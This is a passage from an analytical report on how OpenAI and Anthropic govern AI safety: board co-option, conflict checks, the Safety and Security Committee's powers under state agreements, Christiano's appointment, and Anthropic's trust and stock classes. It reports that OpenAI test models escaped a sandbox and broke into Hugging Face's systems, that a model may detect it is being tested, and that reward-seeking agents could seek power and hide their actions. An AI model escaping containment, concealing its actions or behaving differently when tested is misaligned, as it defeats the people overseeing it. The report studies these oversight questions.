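The share is high by any of these methods. At 82%, the Foundation is about one standard deviation above Coles and colleagues' average. Altman's tenure does not explain the gap, because the average chief executive in their sample had been in office for about eight years, slightly longer than he has. Coles and colleagues also weighted directors by years of service, since newcomers take time to become influential. D'Angelo accounts for about a third of the outside directors' combined years, and the nine later arrivals account for roughly two-thirds. The sample average on the weighted measure was 31% of all directors' years.

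The same calculation for 2023 fits the theory well. At the start of that year, three of OpenAI's nine directors had joined under Altman: Shivon Zilis, Will Hurd and Toner. That put co-option at 33%. By November, Zilis and Hurd had left, and Toner was the only one of the remaining six who had joined under him. The board that dismissed Altman therefore had a co-option of 17%, about a fifth of today's figure. By this measure, the board had become less friendly to Altman, as Ilya Sutskever had been waiting for it to do.

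But Toner's case shows that the figure does not measure directors' loyalty. She was the only co-opted member of that board, and she voted to dismiss Altman. Brockman had welcomed her "deep thinking around the long-term risks" when OpenAI announced her appointment. By contrast, D'Angelo counts as the only outside director from before Altman's time, but his company buys from OpenAI, and Altman proposed him for the board that replaced the old one.

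Taylor joined through a settlement between Altman and the directors who had dismissed Altman. Altman had suggested Taylor, but both sides had to accept him, so he was less Altman's choice than an ordinary recruit would be. Christiano took a seat that OpenAI had to create under its agreements with the attorneys general, and he has publicly criticised how the industry, including OpenAI, handles risk. The formula gives Taylor and Christiano the same weight as any director whom Altman might have recruited personally.

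Co-option is best treated as a reason to ask more questions. OpenAI's board is 82% co-opted, so an outsider should ask who proposed each of the nine co-opted directors, who interviewed them, and whether any of them has voted against the chief executive on something he cared about. OpenAI has published little that would answer these questions.

### David Vélez, Robin Vince and the conflict check

OpenAI put Vélez and Vince on the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Vélez's bank, Nubank, has more than 135 million customers, mostly in Latin America, and Vince's company, BNY, looks after securities for other institutions.

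The OpenAI Foundation said both men had led global institutions through major technological change, credited them with "disciplined governance, resilience", and mentioned their charity work. Taylor said their experience would be valuable "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world". Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, read the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing, which OpenAI was considering for as early as 2027. The two explanations are compatible, since a company about to go public has good reason to want directors who understand regulators, auditors and large investors.

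Not For Private Gain raised a different concern, that both men could have conflicts of interest because they run companies that are OpenAI customers, prominent enough for OpenAI to profile on its website. The profiles are weak evidence of how much money is involved, but they justify a proper check, which would go roughly like this.

The board asks each candidate to disclose his company's contracts with OpenAI, his own investments and any business his company hopes to win. BNY serves listed companies and their investors, so it might want work connected with OpenAI's listing. Vélez was once a partner at Sequoia Capital, which later invested in OpenAI, so the board would want to know whether he still has money in Sequoia's funds.

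Nasdaq's rules provide a rough measure of a candidate's business ties, though they do not yet bind OpenAI. A director is not independent if he is an executive of another company that pays the director's company, or is paid by it, more than 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. For a recipient with annual revenue of $20 billion, the threshold is $1 billion a year, so an executive of a bank that is a very large customer could still pass.

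**A business tie can favour caution on some safety questions and not on others.** A bank that has built services on OpenAI's models wants better and cheaper models soon, and a long delay could upset its plans. But it also has a lot to lose from a model that leaks its customers' data, so it has reason to want caution there. It has much less at stake if a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, because most of that harm would fall on people who are not its customers.

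The remedy for a conflict of interest should depend on the decision. Vélez and Vince should step out of any discussion of their own banks' contracts or prices. For decisions about releasing a model, disclosing their ties to the banks is probably enough, unless one of the banks has a product waiting for it.

After choosing a successor, the board should record its reasoning and tell the public which ties it found and which decisions each director will stay out of.

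OpenAI may have done all of this in private. Its announcement mentioned neither the customer relationships nor any recusal, and Not For Private Gain reports that the company has not disclosed the details of its conflict policy. By contrast, when Christiano joined in September, the OpenAI Foundation added a note about his recusals, although these concerned his government job, not his work on the board.

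The people who judge conflicts of interest at OpenAI have their own. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the company's board decides whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, about two months after those agreements OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. The report card is openly hostile to OpenAI, but it cites evidence from the Musk trial. If Altman and D'Angelo had ruled strictly on the two bankers, they would have had to explain why the same standard did not apply to them. An outside lawyer with no other work from OpenAI could make the first ruling, and the board would have to publish that ruling if it disagreed.

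### Safety specialists or experienced generalists?

In the first months after the 2023 crisis, OpenAI chose generalists for its board. OpenAI (2024) said it added Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Fidji Simo for their experience in "leading global organizations and navigating complex regulatory environments". It chose specialists later, citing AI safety when it appointed Kolter in August 2024. When Ogunlesi joined in January 2025, OpenAI described his knowledge of finance and infrastructure as a complement to its existing expertise, including in AI safety. Kolter and Christiano are the current board's two AI safety specialists.

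There is a good argument for generalists. Someone who has run a bank or a large foundation has seen executives hide bad news and knows how to ask for the figures behind a summary. Vince was responsible for risk at Goldman Sachs, where the job included telling profitable colleagues to stop. Experienced directors may also have more standing with staff and investors in a crisis like OpenAI's. A generalist can also make a living outside AI, so she has less reason to worry about what the industry thinks of her.

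A generalist director depends on others to tell her what to ask. She may not realise, for instance, that a model could have detected that it was being tested. She could hire an adviser, but she would have to judge whether the adviser was any good. A specialist can examine the raw results herself and argue with the engineers who produced them.

Expertise does not guarantee caution. In a 2014 article, Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis and did worse during it. The experts may have understood the risks and thought them worth taking for shareholders. An AI specialist could likewise favor fast development, so a search committee needs to ask candidates about times when they opposed a release or told an employer something it did not want to hear.

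A board of eleven has room for safety specialists as well as generalists who understand finance, law and public companies. OpenAI's board now has many such generalists. When a safety specialist leaves, the board should replace her with another, because the generalists cannot do her part of the work. It would also do well to have at least two specialists. With only one, the other directors cannot tell whether she is right, and the board loses all its safety expertise when she resigns.

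## Tying safety powers to a committee: OpenAI

Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, both AI safety specialists, hold two of the eleven seats on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the other nine members can outvote them. They have more influence on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt the release of a model. That power belongs to the committee, so it should outlast any member who leaves. OpenAI has also promised two state attorneys general that it will keep the committee in place. Its promises protect the committee's powers much better than they protect the quality of its future members.

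### From advice to a power to delay

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, six months after the crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five employees also sat on it, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and safety systems. Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). As chief executive, Altman was therefore helping to review his own company's safety work alongside people he managed.

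Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June, and Kolter in August. Kolter studies how to make machine learning systems robust. In 2023 his team developed an automated way to bypass the safeguards on large language models. When OpenAI announced his appointment, it also mentioned his outside work as chief expert at Bosch, the German engineering company, and chief technical adviser at Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up.

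The review led to a change in the committee. In September 2024 Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman left, as Fortune (2024) reported, and the new list of members did not include Taylor or any employees. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee authority to delay a release until the company dealt with its concerns, but the committee held that authority "along with the full board".

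That phrase leaves it unclear whether the committee could act alone. OpenAI (2025) omitted the phrase the following February, in an update for the AI summit in Paris, and described the authority to delay a release as the committee's own. The directors' written consent of 15 September 2024 set out the committee's powers and might settle the point. OpenAI had not published the consent when Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) asked for its release, and the coalition was still asking in September 2026.

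Up to this point, the committee depended on the board's own decisions. A later board would not have needed outside permission to make the committee advisory again, put Altman back on it or dissolve it.

### What the California memorandum protects

OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025 and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had investigated its plans for a year and a half, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) is dated 27 October 2025, the day before the restructuring closed. Several of its clauses affect what a new member of the SSC inherits.

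Under clause 8, directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. The rule also covers everything SSC members do in that role. It extends to "any successor committee", so OpenAI cannot escape it by replacing the SSC with a committee of another name. OpenAI put the rule in the public benefit article of the company's charter, and clause 7 requires the Foundation's written approval for any amendment to that article. New directors must follow the rule from their first day. Enforcing it would be difficult, though, because a director who privately cares about revenue can nearly always describe a release as good for humanity.

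A committee of one corporation cannot normally give orders to another, so Clause 9 requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send the attorney general this contract and any material amendments "promptly", so the attorney general could receive an amendment after it takes effect.

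Outsiders cannot read the contract either. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has never explained publicly what it counts as "safety and security", so nobody outside can tell which decisions need the committee's approval. This matters because a model can do harm before its release. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The committee's written authority covers "model development and deployment", so it can oversee testing. Whether the company needs the committee's approval to start a risky test, or to resume one after a warning, depends on the contract. Anyone invited to join the SSC should ask to read the contract before accepting.

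Clause 11 contains the committee's strongest power. The SSC "has and will continue to have" authority to require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A successor who thinks the thresholds are too lax can still stop a model. Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested two delays by May 2026. The Foundation must give California advance notice of any material change to this authority, but the clause sets no notice period and gives the attorney general no veto. If OpenAI tried to abolish the power, California could argue in court that the words "will continue to have" forbid it.

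Clause 10 deals with the chair, who must be a director of the Foundation and cannot be a director of the company. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about safety. These rights come with the office, so a successor would have them immediately. They would not have helped the engineer's successor in the earlier example, because the raw test results never went to the board.

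The same clause names Kolter as chair at the closing of the restructuring and sets no qualifications for his successors, not even knowledge of AI. Clause 15 defines an independent director as someone who doesn't work for OpenAI and has no interest that could compromise their judgment, but it applies to the company's board, where the chair cannot have a seat. The memorandum's only test of independence therefore doesn't apply to the chair, who most needs to be independent. OpenAI's unpublished conflict-of-interest policy may cover the chair.

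The other members of the SSC face even fewer conditions. The memorandum requires three of the company's committees, including the audit and pay committees, to consist entirely of independent directors, but it does not require this of the SSC, so Altman could rejoin unless the unpublished 2024 consent forbids it.

Clause 19 lists the events that require 21 days' written notice to the attorney general:

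- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a material cut in the rights of the Foundation's Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

Clause 20 lets the attorney general hire experts to study such a proposal at the Foundation's expense. OpenAI must notify California three weeks before agreeing to move its head office to Texas, for example, but the list of changes that require notice does not include a change of SSC members. OpenAI therefore has no express duty to report that the committee's chair has resigned.

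California might still find out by asking at its regular meetings with OpenAI, but under clause 18 those meetings are with senior company managers and the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee, not the SSC.

Disputes about the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing, so it binds future directors. But attorneys general also leave office, and a successor less interested than Bonta could enforce it weakly or agree to end it.

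### Delaware's conditions

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set similar conditions, which the Delaware Department of Justice summarises in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The SSC stays with the Foundation, it can halt a release even when the thresholds would allow it, and its chair is an observer on the company's board. Kolter was to be chair "initially", so Delaware evidently expected successors, but the summary includes no qualifications for them.

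Delaware's notice condition does not seem to fill the gap in California's notice rules. According to a press release, Delaware's attorney general is to receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which could reasonably include replacing the person who leads decisions on halting a release, but the underlying condition seems narrower. Not For Private Gain, which compares the two agreements paragraph by paragraph, matches Delaware's paragraph 17 with California's clause 19 and gives the same triggers for both, except for the move of headquarters. Obsolete also describes the notice as covering restrictions on the nonprofit's governance rights.

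Replacing one SSC member with another does not change those rights. OpenAI could therefore probably replace the chair without telling Delaware in advance and without breaking the condition. If it changed the chair's powers at the same time, clause 11 would at least require notice to California.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Both agreements required the Foundation to have a second director, besides the chair of the SSC, who did not sit on the company's board, and gave it a year to comply. After nine months, Kolter, the SSC's chair, was still the only one. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, sit on both boards, so neither counted.

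Christiano was appointed on 9 September 2026, 316 days after the restructuring closed and seven weeks before the deadline. He became a voting director of the Foundation, a member of the SSC and a non-voting observer on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation is clear that he is only an observer there, but Axios reported that he had joined both boards, which would have prevented him from being the second nonprofit-only director.

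He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He also founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and said it wanted people who would challenge prevailing assumptions.

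Christiano explained his decision in a personal statement. He thinks AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people, perhaps within months, though it could take several years. Each improvement would then produce better automated researchers, which would make further improvements. He wrote that the field could make more algorithmic progress in the six months after full automation than in nearly a decade before it. Developers train AI agents to obtain as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He thought recent incidents showed that this danger was more than theoretical.

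He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but said these were subjective beliefs without a precise model behind them. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He also wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the appointment alone is weak evidence that OpenAI has become safer.

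Christiano kept his government post, with the recusals described earlier from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. The second recusal is broader than an ordinary conflict rule would require, and it prevents him from testing competitors' unreleased models for the government while he helps oversee OpenAI. These terms are specific to him, and neither agreement includes standard terms for a successor, who would need different ones if they worked for another laboratory or advised an investor.

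Other people who work on AI safety disagreed about whether Christiano should have accepted the role. Some thought it useful for thoughtful people to join powerful institutions, even if they could then say less in public. One person who considered technical work at OpenAI unethical found this role defensible, and trusted Christiano to leave and explain why if it went badly. A researcher who opposed his decision gave up membership of a research centre where Christiano's views are influential, and argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave with less integrity.

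Others asked about the agreement Christiano had signed on leaving OpenAI in 2021, which restricted criticism of the company. He confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and had never discussed it publicly, and said he owned no OpenAI shares. In 2024, OpenAI told most former employees that it would no longer hold them to such terms. The question was still fair, because a safety director's seat is useful partly because the person holding it is willing to speak out when leaving.

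Because the appointment came less than two months after the news about Hugging Face, the *OpenAI Report Card* said it looked more like public relations than good governance. That may be true, but Christiano has the same vote and access whatever OpenAI's motive was.

When the SSC had four members, a majority was three, so Kolter needed two of D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman to agree with him. With Christiano, it has five members if nobody else has joined or left, and a majority is still three. If Kolter and Christiano agree, they need to persuade only one of the others. But those three also sit on the company's board, and together they can outvote the two specialists. The unpublished consent could set a different voting rule. Delaware law also normally lets a board choose the members of its committees, so six of the Foundation's eleven directors could probably change the SSC's membership.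 Nine of the eleven sit on the company's board.

### One "current" director or any two

The California and Delaware texts describe the second nonprofit-only director differently. Clause 14 of California's memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" in addition to the chair. Delaware's text calls for at least two directors, including the chair, who do not serve on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano clearly meet Delaware's requirement.

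Whether they satisfy California depends on what "current" means. If it means someone who was a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum in October 2025, then one of those directors had to give up a seat on the company's board within the year. None is known to have done so, and Christiano was not a director at the signing. If "current" means anyone serving on the Foundation's board when the year ended, he qualifies.

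OpenAI has acted on the second reading but has not stated it outright. The OpenAI Foundation wrote that the appointment "builds on" the structure created in 2025, including the commitments to the attorneys general, but did not claim that the appointment fulfilled clause 14. Neither attorney general is known to have published an interpretation.

OpenAI's critics have accepted the looser reading. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain left out the word "current" when describing the requirement and urged OpenAI to appoint a new person with relevant expertise. *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that Christiano's arrival met the requirement, "but just barely".

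The looser reading also better fits the clause's purpose, which was presumably to give the Foundation another director whose only duty is to the mission. An existing director who left the company's board would have known more than Christiano about OpenAI's recent decisions, but probably much less about AI safety. OpenAI could have both added Christiano and had an existing director leave the company's board, so that eight of the Foundation's eleven directors sat on that board instead of nine.

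California has since sued both the Foundation and the company over a separate matter, the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so a ruling is unlikely to settle the meaning of clause 14. But it shows that California is willing to sue the Foundation as well as the business, which anyone considering a seat on the Foundation's board would want to know.

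### If Kolter left

The chair's position combines rights that OpenAI has promised to maintain with qualities that belong to Kolter or depend on the board's goodwill.

| What Kolter has as chair | Where it comes from | Would the next chair have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A committee that can require safety measures or halt a release | Clause 11 | Yes |
| A committee whose approval the company needs on safety | Clause 9 and an unpublished contract | Yes, on terms outsiders cannot read |
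| Access to the company's board meetings and papers | Clause 10 | Yes |
| No duty to the company's shareholders as one of its directors | Clause 10, which keeps the chair off the company's board | Yes |
| Knowledge of how AI models fail | His own research | Only if the board chooses another specialist |
| Committee colleagues who do not work for OpenAI | The board's decision in 2024 | Probably, but the memorandum does not require it |
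| Working relationships with OpenAI's safety staff | More than two years in the role | No, the successor has to build them |

If Kolter resigned in March 2027 with immediate effect, the SSC would keep its powers, and its four remaining members could still meet. But nobody would have the chair's right to attend the company's board meetings. Christiano could still attend as an observer, but OpenAI might be able to withdraw his access because clause 10 guarantees it only to the chair. The Foundation would have no deadline for naming a new chair. Until it named one, three of the committee's four members would also be company directors.

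Christiano would be the obvious replacement, because he would be the only remaining director who was not on the company's board. Promoting him would keep a specialist in charge of the committee, but the Foundation would again have only one nonprofit-only director, and both agreements call for two. The requirement presumably continues after the first year, since OpenAI could otherwise meet it by having two such directors for a single day, but clause 14 sets no deadline for replacing a nonprofit-only director who leaves later.

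The board could instead ask one of the other nine directors to give up a seat on the company's board and become chair. A lawyer or banker could make that switch in an afternoon, and it would fully comply with clause 10. The new chair would have all the rights in the first four rows of the table but might be unable to tell a strong safety test from a weak one.

Recruiting another specialist from outside would be better for safety but probably slower. Kolter and Christiano joined the board 25 months apart. Kolter could give the Foundation time by delaying his resignation until his successor takes over, but the memorandum does not require him to wait.

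If Christiano left first, the Foundation would have to find another nonprofit-only director. It could appoint someone with no background in AI, and Kolter would again need two allies to win a vote on a committee of four.

### What a share listing would change

The stock market listing OpenAI is preparing need not weaken the Foundation's control. Under clause 2, the Foundation controls the company for as long as it holds the Class N shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up. Not For Private Gain has nevertheless asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contract will remain in force after a listing. The contract is more vulnerable, because new investors might want to narrow the definition of decisions that need the committee's approval, and the change could look like a technical amendment.

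A listing would also bring in new shareholders, who could vote on removing company directors, which takes a two-thirds vote. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's charter bars shareholders other than the Foundation from removing more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine. The Foundation had 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed. If it voted them all to keep a director, removing the director would take about 90% of the remaining shares. Not For Private Gain estimates that a large fundraising in 2026 may have cut the stake to about 22%, which would lower that figure to 86%. Selling new shares in a listing would lower it further.

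Shareholders cannot use this vote to remove anyone from the SSC. Kolter and Christiano have no seats on the company's board. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman could lose theirs and still keep their places on the Foundation's board and the committee, and the Foundation would appoint their replacements at the company. The milder risk is that any of these three who wants to stay on the company's board may hesitate to annoy the shareholders who can vote him off.

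The Foundation has a large financial stake in the company. Its shares were worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), and it will receive more if the company's value reaches a set milestone. Not For Private Gain describes the milestone as a tenfold rise in the share price within fifteen years, and raises the concern that this prospect could bias the SSC towards speed. Clause 8 forbids committee members to consider the financial interests of stockholders, and their own charity is one of the largest stockholders. After a listing, members could see the same day how much a delayed release had reduced the value of the charity's shares.

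Going public would make some of the committee's powers easier to check. A company that lists in the United States must file its charter and bylaws, and usually any contract important enough to affect investors' decisions. If the agreement giving the SSC its approval right is one of those contracts, the public will be able to read which company decisions need the committee's consent.

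## Letting an outside body appoint directors: Anthropic

The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect four of the company's seven directors and choose their replacements when they leave. The trustees also replace departing trustees, so a poor choice of trustee can affect every director the trust elects afterward.

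### How the trust elects directors

The trust began as a committee described in Anthropic's 2021 investment documents. Anthropic did not expect the committee to elect a director before 2023, and used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. After a year-long search, the company's board named the first five trustees in September 2023.

The LTBT is legally a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of managing property for particular people. Its aim is the same public benefit as in Anthropic's charter. The people served by an ordinary trust can sue if the trustees neglect them, but a purpose trust has no such people, so someone else needs the right to sue. The lawyers who designed the trust explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that Anthropic has this right, as do groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough. They mentioned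 no such right for the public.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which the lawyers said would make them reassess one another frequently. Before choosing a new trustee, the current trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but they don't need their agreement. The chief executive is therefore consulted on who joins the body that elects most of the people who oversee him. His influence over the choice depends on how firmly the trustees can refuse him.

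The trustees elect and remove directors through the Class T stock, which has been a single share since September 2026. They have no vote on ordinary stockholder business. They are paid for their time but own no shares in Anthropic. They can ask the company for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but it may refuse if sharing the information would expose customers' confidential information or take clearly unreasonable effort.

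Anthropic phased in the trust's right to elect directors, promising that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It reasoned that an experimental structure needs room for correction, and that a young company often works best when it doesn't have to consult too many people.

### Nine trustees in three years

| Trustee | Main position on joining | Joined | Left | Reason for leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
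| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | September 2023 | Still serving | |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | September 2023 | December 2023 | To avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | September 2023 | April 2024 | Joined the US government's AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | September 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
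| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | September 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 | Took a job at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist at Brookings, former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving | |
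| Christopher Stubbs | Physicist at Harvard | October 2026 | Still serving | |

The trust has five trustee seats, but all five were filled only from September to December 2023. Between the announcement and early December 2026, the seats were vacant about 30% of the time on average, and for roughly 22 of those 38 months there were only three trustees. One seat was still open when Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported the latest appointment.

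Most of these departures look harmless individually. Matheny and Christiano left because other work could have conflicted with the role, and Anthropic (2026) said that Bahl and Robinson had concluded their terms. Cuéllar's departure is harder to judge because he went to work for Anthropic. He served from January until August, when he became the company's first global affairs officer, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

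Nothing suggests that Cuéllar favoured the company as a trustee. But the trust's independence depends on trustees having nothing to gain from Anthropic, including a well-paid job. Others may now wonder whether a trustee who is lenient with the company could be hired next. A waiting period of a year or two between leaving the trust and taking a job at Anthropic would remove most of the doubt. The company would lose some good recruits, since it would often like to employ the same people it wants as trustees.

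### The directors they elected

| Class T director | Background | Appointment announced | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder and head of Confluent, a data software company | May 2024 | May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Still serving |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official and finance executive | February 2026 | Still serving |
| Vas Narasimhan | Head of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | Still serving |

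Anthropic's announcement about Liddell did not say who had appointed him, but the pseudonymous writer loops inferred by process of elimination that the trust had.

Together, the two tables show that only three trustees were in office each time Anthropic announced one of the four appointments. Shah was a trustee for all four, with Bahl and Robinson for the first two and Fontaine and Cuéllar for the others. If the trustees decide by simple majority, two people could have chosen each director.

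The trust was also slow to use its rights. It filled its first seat about eight months after Anthropic announced the trust. TIME reported in May 2024 that the trust would be able to elect two of five directors that summer and three in November. On that schedule, it left its second seat unused for about ten months, until Hastings joined, and its third for about fifteen months, until Liddell joined.

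The trust still lacked a majority after Liddell joined, because Dario and Daniela Amodei and an investors' director, Yasmin Razavi, held three seats. It needed a fourth director on a board of seven and got one on 14 April 2026, when Narasimhan joined. This was about seventeen months later than the schedule TIME reported, but about a year before the four-year limit Anthropic had promised.

The majority lasted less than seven weeks. Kreps resigned in May, which is why loops found a Class T seat vacant in October. loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest, but gave no evidence. The trust is not known to have replaced him by early December, more than six months later.

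### Three against three

After Kreps left, the board had three Class T directors and three others. The charter that loops read, which predates the stock market listing, let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was a director, so he could break ties on most subjects.

Suppose the three Class T directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had wanted to release it. The vote would have been 3–3, and Dario Amodei could have broken the tie in favour of release. With a fourth Class T director also in favour of delay, the board would have voted 4–3 to delay.

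Dario Amodei would presumably have had a conflict of interest in a vote on his own dismissal, so he could not have broken the tie. But a tied motion fails, so he would have kept his job. If Anthropic used Delaware's default quorum of four, the three Class T directors could not have held a board meeting on their own.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* could still correctly describe the Class T directors as a majority because it was referring to the board's "authorized members". Four of the seven authorised seats belong to the trust, even when they are vacant. To know whether the trust can win a vote, an outsider has to count the directors in office.

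This example assumes that the board splits according to who elected each director, and nothing public shows that it ever has. Hastings might side with the Amodeis on a release, and Razavi might side with Narasimhan. But if the trust needs the vote of one of the founders' or investors' directors, it does not have the majority Anthropic designed for it. Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing, so anyone relying on the tie-break should check whether the new charter kept it.

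KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, revealed in October that Anthropic has a board committee for safety and risk. Its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both Class T directors. Narasimhan has run a company whose products need regulators' approval before sale, which is useful experience for judging evidence about safety. Neither is an AI specialist, so the committee would need expert help to question a model's test results.

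The same report describes a nominating and corporate governance committee that includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Anthropic is using its controlled-company exemption to put her there. The committee cannot take away the trust's right to elect the Class T directors, which limits the harm, but an executive still has a formal role in the search for directors.

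### The five classes of stock

Investors had elected Razavi separately, under rights that Anthropic gave them when it created the trust. The listing replaced that arrangement. According to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, the company asked its shareholders to approve a new class of stock giving the seven co-founders collective control of most votes. The registration statement sets out the result:

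| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, and the co-founders personally | General matters and the three directors the trust does not elect, with 49.9% of those votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders, which holds the only share | The same matters as Class A, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
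| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The LTBT, which holds the only share | Electing and removing the four Class T directors | No |

The co-founders and the trust have power over different decisions. The trust decides who holds four board seats and has no vote on the other three. The co-founders decide who holds those three and can win any ordinary stockholder vote, but they cannot vote on a Class T director. Popular AI points out that it makes no sense to add the trust's majority of seats to the founders' 50.1% of votes.

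The founders' control does not depend on their wealth. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven holds about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of Anthropic, so together they own roughly 10%. Each has promised to give away 80% of their holdings, but a co-founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the Class F share. Issuing more stock to the public does not reduce that share's 50.1% either.

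The investors' loss of power has some merit for safety, because a chief executive they can't replace is freer to delay a profitable release. But it also leaves fewer people who can overrule the founders if their judgment fails. The trust is the main check that remains, so it matters who can override it.

### Overriding the trust

In 2023 the lawyers described three ways to change the trust or its rights:

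1. The trustees and the stockholders agree.
2. The trustees and the company's directors agree, but only until the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of stockholders decides without the trustees.

The second route presumably closes because the trustees would otherwise be asking for approval from directors they had mostly chosen. Anthropic calls the third a "failsafe", and the supermajority it requires grows as the trust gains power. Neither the company nor its lawyers gave the percentages in their 2023 descriptions of the trust.

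loops found no override in the pre-listing charter. It allowed the conversion of Class T stock into ordinary shares, but only with the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several other classes. loops concluded that any mechanism for dissolving the trust against its will must be in the trust agreement. The lawyers had said that the agreement, the charter and the main contracts all used the same amendment procedures, so the charter may have changed since 2023, or the procedures may work by reference to one another.

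Mowshowitz concluded from the October 2026 registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This would explain why employees have a class of stock with votes but no financial value. On his reading, an override also requires the founders' support.

Suppose the trust has filled its empty seat and its four directors vote to remove Dario Amodei as chief executive. Four of the seven co-founders disagree, decide to cast the Class F vote for an override, and ask the employees to vote the same way with their Class E stock. If enough employees agree, the founders can overrule the trustees. Otherwise, the trustees keep their power and the board's decision stands.

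A supermajority counted in the same way as votes on general matters would also require the founders' support. The other Class A holders together have less than 49.9% of the vote, so they could never reach even a simple majority against the Class F share. With a hypothetical threshold of 75%, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 24.9 percentage points. That is about half of the Class A vote, and their own Class A shares would count toward it. At 85%, they would need about 70% of the Class A vote.

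Employees had no vote when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but they helped reverse the decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees some of that leverage as a formal right. This could make a dispute more orderly, because staff could express their views without wrecking the company. But most employees of a successful AI company own shares in it and work for the executives whom the trust may want to restrain. The trust's position in a crisis may depend on whether employees put safety ahead of the value of their shares and the wishes of those executives.

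Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share passes to someone not bound by its mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This protection is modest because directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have so much latitude.

### What happens as the founders leave

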